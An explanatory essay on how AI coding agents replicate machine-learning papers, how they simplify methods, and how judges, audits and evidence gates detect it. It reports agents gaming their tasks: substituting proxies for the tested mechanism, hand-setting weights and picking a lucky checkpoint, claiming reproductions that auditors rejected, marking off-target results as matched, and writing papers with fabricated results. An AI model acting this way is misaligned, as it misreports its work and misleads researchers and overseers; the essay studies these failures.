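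A few falsifications don't require rebuilding the method. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations marked all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning in language models as falsified, after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's tables and figures. The agent queried no model. One claim was that accuracy fell by 39.7% between two levels of a task, but the agent calculated that it fell by 39.7 percentage points, or 60.4%.

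An unfaithful build can't cause this kind of failure, because the agent doesn't build anything. The correction is also narrower than "falsified" suggests. Accuracy fell by more than the stated percentage, so the broader claim that the task gets harder still stands. The claim that a larger token budget gives a 2–3% benefit held up less well, since the agent's recalculation gave gains of between about 5% and 16%.

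### How much a failure should change the estimate

Most failed reproductions do depend on a build, and the reader often doesn't know whether it was faithful. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the effect:

chance the claim is false, given a failure = (false claims that fail) / (false claims that fail + true claims that fail)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of published claims are true, and that a faithful build reproduces 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Suppose also that an unfaithful build, which tests something other than the claim, reproduces the result only by luck, 20% of the time, whether or not the claim is true.

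Now suppose there are 1,000 claims, 800 true and 200 false, and 30% of each group get a faithful build. Of the 800 true claims, 240 get a faithful build and 24 of those fail, while 560 get an unfaithful build and 448 of those fail, for a total of 472 failures. Of the 200 false claims, 57 fail with a faithful build and 112 with an unfaithful one, for a total of 169. False claims therefore account for 169 of the 641 failures, or 26%, so a failed reproduction raises the chance that a claim is false only from 20% to 26%.

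| Share of builds that are faithful | True claims that fail (of 800) | False claims that fail (of 200) | Chance that a failed claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 472 | 169 | 26% |
| 60% | 304 | 178 | 37% |
| 90% | 136 | 187 | 58% |
| 100% | 80 | 190 | 70% |

As the builds become more faithful down the table, about the same number of false claims fail, but far fewer true claims do. This accounts for almost all the rise in the chance that a failed claim is false. Even with perfect builds, that chance reaches only 70%, because true claims are so much more common that the few that fail still make up about 30% of the failures.

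The assumed 80% of true claims is not far from the nearest measurement. *ReproBridge* (2026) examined 36 ICML 2026 spotlight papers with official code and got numerically compatible results for 70.3% of 1,463 measurements in their main tables. The true share of sound numbers could be higher, since some of the other measurements failed because the code didn't run or needed too much compute. But a sound number can still support a false claim, for instance when the authors neglected the baseline. If 70% of claims are true instead of 80%, a failure raises the chance that a claim is false from 30% to 38% when 30% of builds are faithful, and to 70% when 90% are.

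The assumed 90% chance that a faithful build reproduces a true claim is probably too high for agents that work from the text, because papers leave out or misdescribe so much. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI pipeline to compare papers with their code and reported a median of seven discrepancies per paper across 87 papers. An agent that builds exactly what such a paper describes may miss a result that the authors really obtained. If that chance were 60%, close to the share of papers that Raff reproduced by hand, a failure would raise the probability that the claim is false to only 35%, even if 90% of builds were faithful.

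Repeated failures add evidence if they are independent. If 30% of builds are faithful, about five independent failures move the estimate as far as one failure does when 90% are faithful. But agents' failures are unlikely to be independent. Two participants may use the same model, and if it drops the same compute-intensive training stage both times, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

Checking whether the build is faithful is more useful than repeating the attempt. In the 30% case, 560 of the 641 failures come from unfaithful builds, and those don't change the chance that the claim is false, which stays at 20%. The other 81 come from faithful builds, and 57 of them (70%) concern false claims, so a reader who could identify those 81 would have real evidence against the papers.

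## How can a simplified method be detected, and can agents be made to keep to the original?

Many simplifications change something that is quick to measure, such as the size of the network or how long it trained, so they can be detected without reading every line of the agent's code. When there are hundreds of runs to grade, a language model can do some of the checking. Developers have also tried to prevent simplification by training agents on replication or by accepting a result only when evidence comes with it.

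### Checks on the code and the logs

Suppose the invented review classifier is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and each of its twelve layers is 768 numbers wide. Depth and width are enough to estimate how many parameters, or learned weights, such a network should have. In each layer, the attention part, which lets each word draw on the others, has four matrices of size width × width. The feed-forward part, which processes each word separately, has two matrices that widen the signal fourfold and narrow it again, adding eight times the width squared. So:

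parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

Twelve layers of width 768 have about 85 million parameters, and two layers of width 128 have about 0.4 million. A single command can print a model's actual parameter count.

The formula leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of learned numbers for every word in the vocabulary. With 30,000 words, the table adds 23 million parameters to the large network and 3.8 million to the small one. Including it would bring the printed totals to about 108 million and 4.2 million, which are easy to tell apart.

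Leaving out stage one shortens the training but doesn't change the parameter count. Training a transformer takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. If a review has 250 tokens, one pass over the two million unlabelled reviews takes 6 × 85 million parameters × 500 million tokens, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 43 minutes for that, and about one minute for a pass over the 50,000 labelled reviews. With ten passes in each stage, stage one would take about seven hours and stage two about eleven minutes. A run logged at fifteen minutes of GPU time can't have included stage one as the paper describes it.

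Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and papers seldom give a figure to compare them with. Salunkhe and colleagues found the expected compute in only 20 of their 100 papers and had to estimate it for the rest. Even a rough comparison can be useful, though. For the papers given the largest budget, 96 hours on an H100 (a data-centre GPU), the agents' 48 runs used 6.2% of the time allowed, and only one run reproduced its paper's result. Low compute is a reason to check the run, since the agent may have shrunk the method, scaled it down openly or failed to start the training.

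Some simplifications leave both numbers looking normal. In Trehan and Chopra's image-reconstruction project, for example, the code included the new loss but didn't connect it to the network it was meant to train. A reader can catch this by running one training step twice from the same starting weights, once with the loss and once without, using the same seed so that random variation doesn't affect the comparison. If that network's weights come out identical, the loss isn't connected. The test takes seconds.

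The longer version of this test trains the whole method with and without the component. In the invented paper, removing stage one lowers the score by five points, so if a replication scores the same without it, its stage one is probably faulty. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Agents had to reproduce a figure showing how much an automated reviewer of papers improves when it criticises and revises its own reviews. One agent built a full version with five rounds of revision and a final summary review, and the revision improved accuracy. Another, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, used a single prompt asking for a critique, and accuracy barely changed. An effect can also be missing because the run is too small or the published claim is false, so a missing effect shows which component to check but not why the effect is missing.

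Readers can also check whether the code uses the plotted variable. One of the figures given to these agents tests whether a model trained on materials at low temperature still works at high temperature. Codex generated both sets of data with the same function, which had no temperature setting, so the plot's labels showed a temperature difference that was not in the data.

A baseline needs its own check, and the easiest is to compare its score with the published one. If the replication's baseline scores 79% and the old classifier's published score is 88%, the baseline is probably a stand-in or badly tuned. If it scores close to 100%, the data are probably easier than the real reviews.

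| Change to the invented classifier | Parameter count | GPU time | Score without stage one | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two narrow layers | Far too low | Far too short | May fall as expected | 88%, as published |
| No stage one | As expected | Minutes instead of hours | There is nothing to remove | 88%, as published |
| Logistic regression as the baseline | As expected | As expected | Falls as expected | 79% |
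| Made-up reviews, as many as the real ones | As expected | As expected | Barely changes | Close to 100% |
| A measured 90% changed to 92% in the results table | As expected | As expected | Falls as expected | 88%, as published |

None of these checks catches the edited number. For that, someone has to find the run that produced it.

### Testing a part before the full run

Finding a fault before the long training run wastes less compute than finding it afterwards. Salunkhe's team had a language model read the transcripts of their 400 runs and describe what happened in each. In the runs that reproduced a result, agents that had to rebuild part of a method first tested that part against a number in the paper. The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it this way.

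Two runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash show the difference between a checked replacement and an unchecked one. In one, the authors' scoring program ran out of memory, so the agent rewrote it and showed that the new version did the same job by checking it against the original. In the other, a software package would not install, so the agent wrote its own version but never checked it, and the auditor disqualified the result.

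In the invented example, an agent could train the old classifier first and check that it reaches about 88% before starting the seven-hour stage one. If it gets 79%, something is wrong with the data, the scoring or the baseline, and the agent can look for the fault while it still has its budget.

A smoke test, which runs the code briefly on a small amount of data, is much less informative. It shows that the program doesn't crash, but a two-layer network passes as easily as a twelve-layer one. Agents used smoke tests in 45 of the 73 successful runs (62%) and in 148 of the 299 failed runs that had a description (49%).

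The evidence for testing parts against the paper is also limited. In 58 of the 73 successful runs, the agent ran the authors' main script, and only 13 successes came from papers without released code, so the comparison includes few rebuilt methods. A more capable agent might also be more careful and more likely to succeed, in which case telling a weaker agent to run the tests would help less than the counts suggest.

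### How far to trust an automated judge

Tracing numbers to runs takes a person hours, so benchmarks give the job to language models. PaperBench's judge agreed with human graders at an F1 of 0.83, and Salunkhe's auditor at 0.82. F1 compares two lists, here the items that the judge passed and the items that people passed:

F1 = 2 × (items on both lists) / (items on the judge's list + items on the people's list)

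Two judges can have the same F1 score even if one wrongly passes almost twice as many runs as the other. Suppose people pass 70 runs, a judge passes 75, and 60 runs are on both lists. The judge's F1 is 120/145 = 0.83, and 15 of its passes are mistakes. A more lenient judge that passes 99 runs, including all 70 that people passed, has an F1 of 140/169, which is also 0.83, but 29 of its passes are mistakes. A reader who wants to catch simplified methods would much prefer the stricter judge.

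The two published figures also measure different things. PaperBench's covers single rubric requirements, such as whether the code rescales a reward correctly, while Salunkhe's covers the verdict that a whole run reproduced its result. Only one person graded each of Salunkhe's runs, so the 0.82 doesn't show how often two careful graders would have disagreed.

PaperBench's judge can miss a simplification in a long submission because it sees only the ten files that look most relevant to the requirement. For example, an agent might write a network whose default is the correct twelve layers, then set the number to two in a small settings file. If that file isn't among the ten, the network will look correct to the judge.

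Salunkhe's auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, works from the whole record of a run. It traces each number to its run and compares the data split, scale and procedure with a configuration the team fixed in advance. If the logs are inconclusive, it writes its own scoring script and recomputes the result from the run's saved outputs. An agent that changed 90% to 92% in its table would fail this check if it had saved its predictions.

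The team also limited how lenient the auditor could be. The auditor records each violation as a flag with a severity, and ordinary code turns the flags into a score. The score is zero if the agent copied a number from the paper, hard-coded a constant, or used a proxy value in place of the target, however good the rest of its work is.

The auditor doesn't rerun the experiment, so it depends on what the run saved. It also concentrates on one result per paper, so it probably gives less attention to parts of the method that hardly affect that result. PaperBench's hundreds of requirements cover such parts better. Even a careful audit leaves some failures unexplained. Salunkhe's team found 76 runs in which the agent followed the method but missed the target. Since no person had reproduced the papers on the same machines, the team couldn't separate the agent's errors from differences in seed or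 hardware.

### Training an agent on replication

Falck and colleagues, at the lab Inherent, tried to prevent simplification by training an agent to replicate papers. Their training environment, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blanked out. It has one hour on a seventh of an H200 GPU to run the experiment and redraw the figure. Few modern experiments fit within those limits, so the agent is told to run the most faithful scaled-down version, with a smaller model, fewer steps or fewer seeds. It is also told that it will lose marks for scaling down an experiment that would have fitted. If the paper's main contribution is a method, the agent has to build it in full, though it may use libraries for everything else.

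Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. The rubrics have five parts:

- how closely the new figure resembles the published one
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
- whether it followed the rules and reported honestly

One rubric shows how scaling down an experiment faithfully differs from simplifying its method. The paper being reproduced tests whether extra connections called peepholes help LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, learn precise timing. An agent can earn full marks on the third part with fewer seeds and only a few of the time intervals, as long as it builds the network both with and without peepholes. It gets about half marks if it uses the same ready-made LSTM for both, or leaves out one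 of the three peephole connections. If it builds only one of the two networks, it gets no marks because it has nothing to compare that network with.

The judge is Codex, running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's code and action log and the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It scores each of five parts from 0 to 1, and the total is their unweighted average, so an agent that scored 0 for implementation and 1 for everything else would get 0.8. A wrong method would usually lower the score for the claim too, but a good total does not guarantee that the agent implemented the published method.

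The agent, Faraday, started as Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. It plans the work and leaves the programming to Codex, which it calls as a tool. Falck's team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Faraday made eight attempts at each task, and training compared each attempt with the other seven:

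advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of the other seven

If one attempt scores 0.8 and the others average 0.5, its advantage is +0.3, and training makes the choices in that attempt more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely. Since an attempt may contain one good decision among many poor ones, the judge also divided the credit among the agent's steps. When the team removed this division late in training, the agent's scores collapsed after about 50 updates.

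Faraday never sees the rubric, so it can't write its code to fit the wording. But it can still learn which habits the judge tends to score highly.

### Whether Faraday builds the method more faithfully

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks and had made more than 200 attempts at each by the end of training. The other 68 tasks, from papers that apply AI to fields such as chemistry and weather forecasting, are a fairer test. Faraday scored higher than both models on 60% of these, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

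On the training tasks, for which Falck and colleagues break down the scores, Faraday did better than Claude on experimental depth, supporting the claim and matching the figure, but only about equalled it on implementing the paper's method and on scientific integrity. So training produced an agent that gets more done in its hour, but the scores don't show that it keeps to the published method more closely than the best existing agent.

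The individual runs look more impressive. Falck's team read those in which Faraday had its largest lead and found that the other agents had often skipped the thing that the figure was meant to test:

- One paper describes a program that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own code, and the figure shows whether the improvements carry over to other settings. Faraday ran the search for improvements. The rival agent wrote an "improved" program by hand and tested that.
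- Voyager is an agent that learns skills in a game and reuses them on new tasks. Claude gave its version a ready-made library that already contained skills for solving the test tasks, so it had nothing to learn.
- Another paper searches for new molecules with a network that turns any point in its learned space into a molecule. Codex simplified the network so much that it couldn't produce molecules, and every molecule in its figure came from the dataset.

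In a fourth case, the agents had to train an LSTM to produce regular pulses, and training failed at first. Codex, working alone, steered the network with specially chosen starting weights and extra loss terms, then picked a saved copy that happened to show the right behaviour. In Faraday's run, the coding agent also took a shortcut and began setting the weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. This suggests a supervising model can help even when the model it supervises is much larger.

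These cases show that strong agents still made such substitutions in 2026, but not how often, because the team chose the runs that Faraday had won by the widest margins. That selection would leave out runs in which Faraday took the shortcut and a rival didn't.

### How well the judge matches people

Nearly all the evidence for Faraday comes from the same kind of judge used to train it. If the judge misses some kind of simplification, Faraday may have learned to use it, and the test scores would not show this. The judge's agreement with people therefore matters.

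Falck and colleagues asked 19 PhD students and PhD holders to rank six attempts at the same task from best to worst, without knowing which agent had made each one. The team compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. The team also tested a simpler judge that used one general prompt for every task.

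| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Replica's judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Replica's judge and people | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and people | 0.15 | 58% |

Replica's judge is much more consistent than people are, which makes it useful for training, but it agrees with people only a little more often than the 50% expected from chance. The team deliberately chose ten tasks on which Replica's judge and a second judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair, people sided with Replica's judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.109). Falck and colleagues conclude that the judge reliably captures human taste, but these results support a weaker claim. People also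 disagreed with one another a good deal, so no judge could have matched them all.

In a second study, people put Faraday above both Claude and GPT-5.5 in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with about a third expected by chance. The study included only sets of attempts in which the judge had put Faraday at least 0.2 ahead of both rivals. People therefore disagreed with the judge in 12 of 41 cases where it had clearly favored Faraday. Falck and colleagues say this study can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

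They also showed four authors Faraday's versions of figures from their papers. The authors praised parts of the work, and one noted that the code followed an equation in the paper more closely. Another thought that Faraday had chosen too easy a problem. A judge may find this weakness hard to see, because a scaled-down experiment can include every part of a method and still be too easy to put it to a real test.

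Two further tests are hard to interpret. In one, agents had up to eight hours and eight large GPUs, enough to run the experiments at full scale. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight tasks, with one attempt each, but nobody had compared the judge with people on runs of that size. In the other, Claude rewrote papers so that agents couldn't rely on remembering the published result, and Faraday beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 tasks. In half of those tasks, the rewritten paper made a different claim from the original, usually the opposite one. If the original claim is true, an honest experiment should contradict the rewritten one, so a high score for matching the new figure could be a bad sign.

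### Instructions alone

Training a model is expensive, and telling an existing agent not to simplify would be easier. Falck's team tested this approach by improving the prompt for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds. In each round, the agent attempted ten tasks eight times each, and Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote the prompt based on the attempts and the judge's comments.

The final prompt warns in detail against simplified methods. It tells the agent to list every condition and constant in the figure before writing any code, and it forbids replacing the real mechanism with a proxy. If the full experiment won't fit, the agent should run a smaller range of cases and keep the property that the figure tests. The prompt also tells the agent not to submit early, because earlier attempts often ended with more than 40 of the 60 minutes unused.

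With this prompt, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as before and remained behind Faraday. Falck and colleagues conclude that prompting can't achieve what training did. One optimised prompt for one model can't establish that, but the prompt did name the relevant mistakes, so a warning in the instructions is probably not enough. But they report only the overall score, so the prompt may have made the agent build methods more faithfully while lowering its marks elsewhere.

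### Refusing to finish without evidence

The workflow in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, by Atharva Hans and Ilias Bilionis, controls when an agent can declare its work finished, without changing the model. The agent, Codex running GPT-5.4, works on reproducing one result at a time and can mark it as matched only when the agent's records pass the workflow's checks. Among other things, the records must link the output to the code, settings, seed and the passages of the paper that justify the method.

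The agent must write down how it will judge each target before it looks at the output, so it can't relax the standard after a disappointing result. The program that checks the records also compares digital fingerprints of the agent's files with those of the paper's figures, to catch direct copies. Under a condition called the completion gate, the work counts as complete only when every target is matched, no target is still in progress and the final report exists. Because agents tend to stop early, Hans and Bilionis also queued ten prompts telling the agent to reopen its work and continue.

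The workflow was tested on four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover physical equations, with three runs for each paper. The agent matched all 158 targets it had listed, and each run took 1.2 to 13 hours. It replaced 25 earlier runs with corrected ones, but the old runs remain in the records, so a reader can see what it changed.

Matching every target did not mean getting the same numbers. Hans and Bilionis picked 13 quantities for which the papers gave a clear scale of accuracy and checked each in all three runs, making 39 checks. In 37 of them, the agent's result was within a limit that they had set from the papers. In the other two it was well outside:

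| Quantity | Error in the agent's result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solution of the Schrödinger equation, one run | 4.8% | 1% |
| A coefficient in the Navier–Stokes equations, one run | 16.4% | 10% |

The agent had marked both as matched, and the gate had accepted them, because each met the standard the agent had set for itself. Even the results within the limits varied widely. The error in one coefficient of another equation was 7.3% in one run, 0.14% in the next and 0.014% in the last.

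The agent's standards also changed between runs. For one paper, all three runs chose the same type of test for only 5 of 11 claims. In some runs the agent treated a claim as a number to match, and in others as a general pattern to reproduce. A pattern is much easier to match, so the choice of test can decide whether a simplified method passes.

The number of targets varied too. One paper had 8 in two runs and 25 in the third, which listed a figure's panels separately. "All targets matched" can therefore mean quite different amounts of checking. In the final review, the agent is asked to look for claims it missed, but this is the same agent that wrote the original list.

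An agent that left out stage one of the invented classifier would have to write a method record without it, and a person comparing that record with the paper could see that the stage was missing. The program checks that the record exists and is consistent with the files, but it can't check whether the agent understood the paper correctly. Hans and Bilionis also acknowledge that a matched target may leave out part of the paper's claim.

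Hans and Bilionis did not run the same agent without the workflow, so it is unknown how much the gate contributed. The four papers are also well known, and the model may have seen code for their methods in training even though the rules barred it from using the authors' code. Salunkhe's team avoided one of the weaknesses by fixing the target and the margin of error before the agent started. Hans and Bilionis could do the same by giving the agent a list of targets written by someone else.

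## What does this imply for automated research?

Readers catch most simplified methods by comparing them with the paper, for example by checking the agent's baseline against the published score or the size of its network against the published description. When an agent runs a new experiment, there is no paper to compare it with, and the agent's own report may be the only account of what it built. Few researchers have checked how faithfully agents build methods in new research, so some of the missing data has to be estimated by calculation.

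### Gains over a weak baseline

Suppose an agent develops a new classifier that scores 79 on a test set. The best existing method would score 78 if someone built and tuned it properly, but the agent writes a quick stand-in that scores 74. It then reports a gain of five points when the real gain is one:

apparent gain = real gain + baseline's shortfall = (79 − 78) + (78 − 74) = 1 + 4

In a replication, a reader who knows that the old method scores 78 will ask why the agent got 74. In new research, the reader has a score to compare against only if someone has already run the old method on the same test set. If the agent built its own test set, 74 looks as plausible as 78.

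Running more seeds doesn't correct for a weak baseline. Suppose each method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a careful agent would call a one-point gain inconclusive, while a five-point gain looks decisive. With five seeds per method, the standard deviation of the difference in mean scores falls to about 0.6 points, and a five-point gain is about eight standard deviations. The agent becomes more certain of a gain that comes mostly from the weak baseline.

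A weak baseline also makes ideas that should have failed look like improvements. Suppose an agent tries nine variants that score 71, 72 and so on up to 79. If the true baseline scores 78, only one variant beats it, but five beat a weaker stand-in that scores 74. Three of those five are worse than the existing method and one only equals it. An agent that keeps only the best variant still picks the right one and only overstates its advantage. An agent that reports all five as improvements, or combines them, does more damage.

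Something like this may have happened in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where an agent reported beating an existing method using its own rewrite of that method. But nobody has tested how good the rewrite was.

### Good ideas that fail a bad test

A poor implementation can also make a good idea look useless. An agent might test a new training stage on a network too small to benefit from it, see no gain and move on. In a replication, the published success would give someone a reason to look for a fault. A new idea has no earlier result to compare against, and its failure isn't surprising because most new ideas fail.

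Suppose, as in the example of the failed reproductions, that 30% of builds are faithful, that a faithful build of a good idea shows an effect 90% of the time, and that an unfaithful one shows an effect by luck 20% of the time. A good idea then passes its first test with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the agent discards 59% of its good ideas. If every build were faithful, it would discard 10%. If the agent tested each failed idea a second time and the two attempts were independent, about 65% of good ideas would pass at least once. The same agent may well take the same shortcut twice, though, in which case the second test would save fewer ideas.

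Good ideas that are wrongly rejected are harder to discover than false gains. Someone who adopts a method that doesn't work will probably notice eventually, but nobody has a reason to return to an idea that an agent has recorded as a failure. An agent can also claim more than its tests support, as when Kirgis's TabPFN agent concluded from mostly small tests that no suitable detector could exist.

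### Work that builds on the wrong method

Suppose an agent proposes two-stage training, skips stage one, and reports its score of 79 as the result of both stages. A second agent trusts this report and tries to improve stage one by adding more unlabelled reviews. It implements both stages, scores 83, and credits the four extra points to the additional reviews. But the 79 came from stage two alone, so some or all of the gain may come from running stage one at all.

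A third agent that surveys the field would find two papers that seem to agree on the value of two-stage training, although the experiments in the first never tested it. Such errors spread more often when fewer readers open the code, and agents that collect ideas from summaries may open it less often than people do.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that take a research topic and produce a finished manuscript. Human reviewers found that one paper, written by a system called AI Researcher, referred to a causal-inference module that was missing from the implementation. The paper's experimental section also still contained template placeholders where the name of the dataset should have been.

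### Judging the papers that agents write

Gaddipati's team started with eight papers that won awards at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They reduced each paper to a specification of its hypotheses, experimental design, metrics and main findings, then converted that into the input each system accepts. These inputs ranged from a full abstract to little more than a list of references, and the systems had to fill in the missing details. The team wanted coherent, plausible research papers, not exact reconstructions, so the results are better evidence of the quality of AI-written research than of how faithfully agents rebuild a method.

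The six systems produced 45 manuscripts in 48 attempts. Eight were too short to review. Three AI reviewers assessed the other 37 on a platform developed for a conference of AI scientists, and ten were accepted. Three people with graduate-level research experience then reviewed each of the ten, and most ratings fell between borderline reject and reject. These human reviewers noted fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

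The results section of *MLReplicate* reports the 59% as a share of evaluations, so it doesn't show how many of the ten accepted papers contained a hallucinated claim. The abstract applies the figure to the papers themselves, but no share of ten papers can equal 59%. Reviewers answered a yes-or-no question about hallucinations, so the figure also doesn't distinguish an invented experiment from a real one with an exaggerated conclusion. The team told the reviewers that AI systems wrote the papers, to keep them from being too charitable, and this may have made them stricter.

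Reviews of papers by one system, CycleResearcher, suggest that reading a manuscript is a poor way to find out which experiments were run. CycleResearcher writes papers without running experiments, so it can't have measured any new results in them. Yet reviewers noted fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of any system, and rated them slightly higher than the other systems' papers. The reviewers probably missed some invented results. Gaddipati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the experiments behind the manuscripts.

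They also conclude that a system's design matters more than the computing it uses, because the cheapest system, CycleResearcher, did better with human reviewers than the most resource-intensive one, AI Researcher. This comparison can't support a general conclusion about computing. CycleResearcher cost $0.46 per paper partly because it ran no experiments, and AI Researcher, which cost a median of $17.72, had only one paper in the human review.

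Automated reviewers could not replace human reviewers. Across the ten papers, their overall ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones (r = 0.29, not statistically significant), though their soundness ratings correlated more strongly (r = 0.77). Salunkhe and colleagues point out that when the developers of Agent Laboratory, another of the six systems, evaluated its papers, AI reviewers gave an average of 6.1 out of 10 and people gave 3.8. In a separate evaluation of AI Researcher, the share of its papers judged comparable to the human originals ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on which model did the judging.

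The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the 59% is an outdated estimate of how often agents fabricate. Detecting a missing experiment from the text is hard regardless of the model's age, and better writing may make it harder.

### Replication scores as a measure of research ability

AI developers want to know when their models can do AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make risks grow faster than safeguards. Several have written safety frameworks that tie particular capabilities to particular precautions. Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as a source of evidence for these frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

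Simplification biases such evidence up or down, depending on who does the scoring. An auditor that checks the code marks a simplified build down, so the score may understate what the model could achieve with better prompting or more persistence. An agent that reports a simplified build as a success overstates what it achieved. Salunkhe's four agents claimed many more reproductions than the auditor confirmed, and ranking them by self-reports would have put MiniMax-M2.7 above DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the reverse of the auditor's order.

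For a safety framework, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the developer may add precautions too late. Some low scores seem to reflect a lack of persistence. In Salunkhe's benchmark, runs that failed to reproduce a result used 29% of their computing budget on average. On PaperBench, o1 nearly doubled its score when the scaffold stopped it from quitting. But a developer that blames every low score on poor prompting can no longer use the scores to measure ability, and a model that must constantly be told to continue can't yet do research unaided.

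An agent's measured success also depends on whether partial reproductions count. On papers whose code and data were public but whose trained weights were not, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully reproduced 27% of the results and got at least a partial result on 67%.

Scores also depend on how much of the method the agent has to build. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company uses CORE-Bench, which gives agents a paper's code and data, as evidence of research ability. Anthropic calls reproducing existing research a prerequisite for original research, and says that AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Salunkhe's agents did much worse as the authors released less:

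| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's reproduction rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, no trained weights | 27% |
| No code, public datasets | 15% |

Two differences between the benchmarks help explain why agents could saturate one and fail most of the other. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results its developers could regenerate from the code, while Salunkhe's team kept papers whose released files might be faulty. Salunkhe's team also left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of its tests because of their cost. Even so, CORE-Bench measures the ability to run a method that someone else has built, so an agent that saturates it may still simplify a method when it has to write the code itself.

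Even a perfect replication score would cover only part of research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides AI research and development into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Replication tests building, running and some analysis, but the original paper already specifies what to work on and most of the design. Kirgis's agents had to make those decisions themselves, and although they could do all the engineering, they wrote papers that the graders rejected.

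### When simplifying does no harm

Researchers routinely try an idea on a small model first, or on a tenth of the data, because testing every idea at full scale would cost too much. Salunkhe and colleagues found that although papers usually emphasize their largest model or full set of tests, a smaller experiment can typically support the same claim. Researchers also compare new methods with badly tuned baselines, as those in metric learning did long before agents wrote code. It is therefore fairer to compare agents with busy researchers than with ideal ones, but no study has measured how often researchers take these shortcuts in their unpublished work.

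A simpler method can also be a better one. An agent that drops a training stage in a replication has failed to build the method it was asked for, but if it drops the stage in new research and gets the same score, it has found that the stage may be unnecessary and should report that. The harm comes from calling the result a two-stage method or comparing it with a baseline that the agent also simplified.

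Salunkhe's team ran four agents once on each paper and did not test the best commercial models, which would probably have reproduced more than 15% of the papers without code. But stronger models still take shortcuts. In the runs that Falck and colleagues examined, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the mechanism that a figure was meant to test.

Agents seem to do best where someone can check the result without knowing how the agents got it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which public benchmarks already measure. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each fault while largely preserving the model's general ability. Chen did the work in a fellowship programme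 run by Anthropic.

The strongest methods significantly reduced the faults. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, to audits of longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large as the one they worked on. Starting the agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

These agents had no published method to be faithful to. If one of them simplified its own idea and the model still became less deceptive on the held-out benchmark, the simplification didn't matter for that purpose. The held-out tests also help detect a model that has only learned to do well on the benchmark used in training, but they don't test the agent's explanation of why its method works, which could be wrong if the code differs from the description. The results for the strongest methods don't show how a typical attempt turned out.

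Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures. For a fault that nobody can yet measure, such as a kind of deception that no benchmark covers, the agent would have to invent both the test and the fix. A crude test could make the fix look successful, just as a weak baseline makes a new classifier look better than it is.

### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI and Anthropic now base their claims about automated research mainly on how their own staff use agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour.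 Researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

Running more experiments speeds up progress only if the experiments test what they are supposed to test. An agent that tests ten ideas a day against a weak baseline produces false gains ten times as fast as an agent that tests a single idea. OpenAI cautions that numbers like these are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that its computing power has grown over the same period.

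OpenAI's data on task success are more informative. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and the company counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI doesn't explain what it accepted as proof of success, so a task might still count if the agent built something simpler than the researcher had asked for. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the researcher stepped in at least once. If researchers did so to catch shortcuts, that may be one reason the tasks succeeded. Tasks of "a few days" are longer still, and OpenAI says that more complex tasks need more steering.

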